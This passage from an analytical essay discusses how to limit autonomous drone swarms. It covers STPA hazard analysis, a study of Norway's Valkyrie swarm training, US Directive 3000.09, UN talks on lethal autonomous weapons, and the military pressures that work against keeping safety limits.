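Designers still have to find out where a swarm needs limits. One method is Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Older methods typically start from a part that might break and trace the consequences, but engineers using STPA start from the harm they want to prevent. They then map who or what gives orders, who or what carries them out, and which reports come back. For every order, they ask whether it could be missing when needed, be given when it would do harm, come too early or too late, or end too soon or last too long.

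The officer's order to halt the drones over the valley could go wrong in several ways. The officer might never give it, because the screen shows only one loss. The order might bunch the drones together around the pylon, or arrive after the disturbance has spread. The halt might last so long that the batteries run down. For each danger, the engineers work out how it could arise and write a constraint on the design, for example that drones must keep a minimum distance from obstacles and from one another while they halt. They do not have to predict that a faulty satellite-navigation receiver will start the disturbance, but they still need a map of the system good enough to show which orders matter.

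Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, used a version of STPA that covers coordination to analyse Valkyrie, a swarm system of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They observed a five-day course in which operators learned to manage up to three drones, first in a simulator and then in flight. The operators alternated between directing the mission and handling launches, landings and batteries. The researchers examined voice recordings, system messages and observers' notes for nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication and predictability.

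Operators sometimes could not tell whether an instruction was an order or a colleague's suggestion, particularly while swapping jobs, and this delayed tasks. Frequent alerts caused them to miss other signals. The fallback software worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensors it would prioritise and whether the drones would continue their tasks. The hazards often involved several elements of coordination, so fixing only one might not remove them.

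These problems arose with only three drones, so they would probably be worse with ten cells and several people in charge. The researchers recommended clearer displays of who has authority, better training and stronger fail-safe software. They also reported that the constraints from their analysis improved how well people and drones worked together, but they gave no before-and-after measurements. Their findings are better evidence that STPA can locate control problems than that it solves them. If an analyst discovers that an order will always come too late, someone still has to loosen the coupling or let software act alone.

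### What governments require or propose

The main American rule on such limits is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Scharre quotes the 2012 version, which aimed to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", such as attacks on people the operators did not mean to target. A revision in January 2023 required autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they could not, they had to stop or seek an operator's input. The revision also required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not human approval of every attack.

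How the directive applies depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that the Pentagon's drive to put AI into weapons had exposed a lack of agreement on the term's meaning, and recommended updating the existing definitions.

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. Their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS, negotiated over a draft that its chair proposed in 2024. In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version from December of that year, a weapon is unlawful if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of its attacks as the law of war requires. Several measures have the weaker status of things states "should" do:

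- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system can make on its own;
- prevent a system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.

The draft treats "one or more weapons" working together as a system, so a whole swarm could count as one system with a single limit on its attacks. It is less clear whether drones that reassign targets among themselves are changing their mission parameters. The draft does not address spacing, links between drones or shared software, so most of its measures would limit the damage from a failure without loosening the swarm's coupling.

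The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate could affect swarms much more. On a strict reading, it could cover any interactively complex swarm, which would probably include many large, dense ones. On a lenient reading, a commander would only need to anticipate which area and targets the swarm might hit, not how each drone will move.

Governments have been slow to agree even on voluntary limits. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group of governmental experts concluded in 2023 that states should limit targets, duration and scope. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a final report from the group's last session, which ended on 4 September 2026. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye says that the references to control create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control.

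Before that last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed stricter, binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. These rules would probably allow attacks on a tank but not on a house that soldiers were using. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the treaty's 128 member states failed in November to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

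Even binding limits could have little effect. Longo warns that when organizations turn principles into logs and checklists, they may demonstrate control only on paper. A commander could comply with a rule on area by drawing a box around an entire province. To reduce the risk of accidents, the box would have to be small enough for the commander to know what is in it.

### Pressure to remove the limits

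Each of these measures reduces the swarm's fighting value, so an armed force at war has a reason to drop them. If the defence in the earlier example can stop only twenty drones at a time, the attacker is tempted to send the cells in together and link them. If an enemy jams the radio, waiting for permission becomes a greater disadvantage. Scharre also expects an adversary's faster weapons to create more situations in which people react too slowly.

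The United States is moving quickly in this direction. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported in June that the president had told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the next steps in early December. None of this removes a particular safety limit, but an organization under pressure to field weapons quickly is likely to find such limits inconvenient.

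Perrow had seen competition undo modular designs before. After the Great Depression, American banks had to keep ordinary lending separate from riskier investment business. A separation that has worked for decades can look unnecessary, and in 1999 the government let one firm do both. Perrow argued that the riskier business came to dominate, and that tight coupling then helped failures spread through the financial system in 2008.

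Commanders also need weapons they can predict. Scharre warns of mass fratricide, in which a flaw or an enemy hacker turns large numbers of autonomous weapons against their own side. An officer with soldiers nearby has good reason to refuse a swarm that might do this, however well it fights on average. Armed forces have accepted limits on autonomous weapons before. By Scharre's count in 2016, more than 30 countries had air and missile defences that could fire on their own under human supervision. They used these defences to protect bases and vehicles, aimed them at objects rather than people, and kept operators close enough to switch them off. This precedent is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy case because missiles come to the defender, so confining the defences to a small area does little to reduce their usefulness.

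Between 1915 and 1963 the American submarine force lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, the navy introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme of design, inspection and testing. By 2003 the navy had lost one more submarine, which the programme had not certified. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply the same rigour to all their autonomous weapons. Rigour has lapsed even in the handling of nuclear weapons, as in 2007, when an American bomber carried six of them across the country without its crew knowing.

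Submariners also had an unusually strong reason to support SUBSAFE, because they were aboard the submarines. Perrow thought organizations accept more risk when other people bear the losses. Armed forces are therefore more likely to keep limits that protect their own troops, such as separate cells, than limits that mainly protect civilians. The law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks, but the Geneva talks have not produced binding limits on how long a swarm may hunt or how many targets it may attack.
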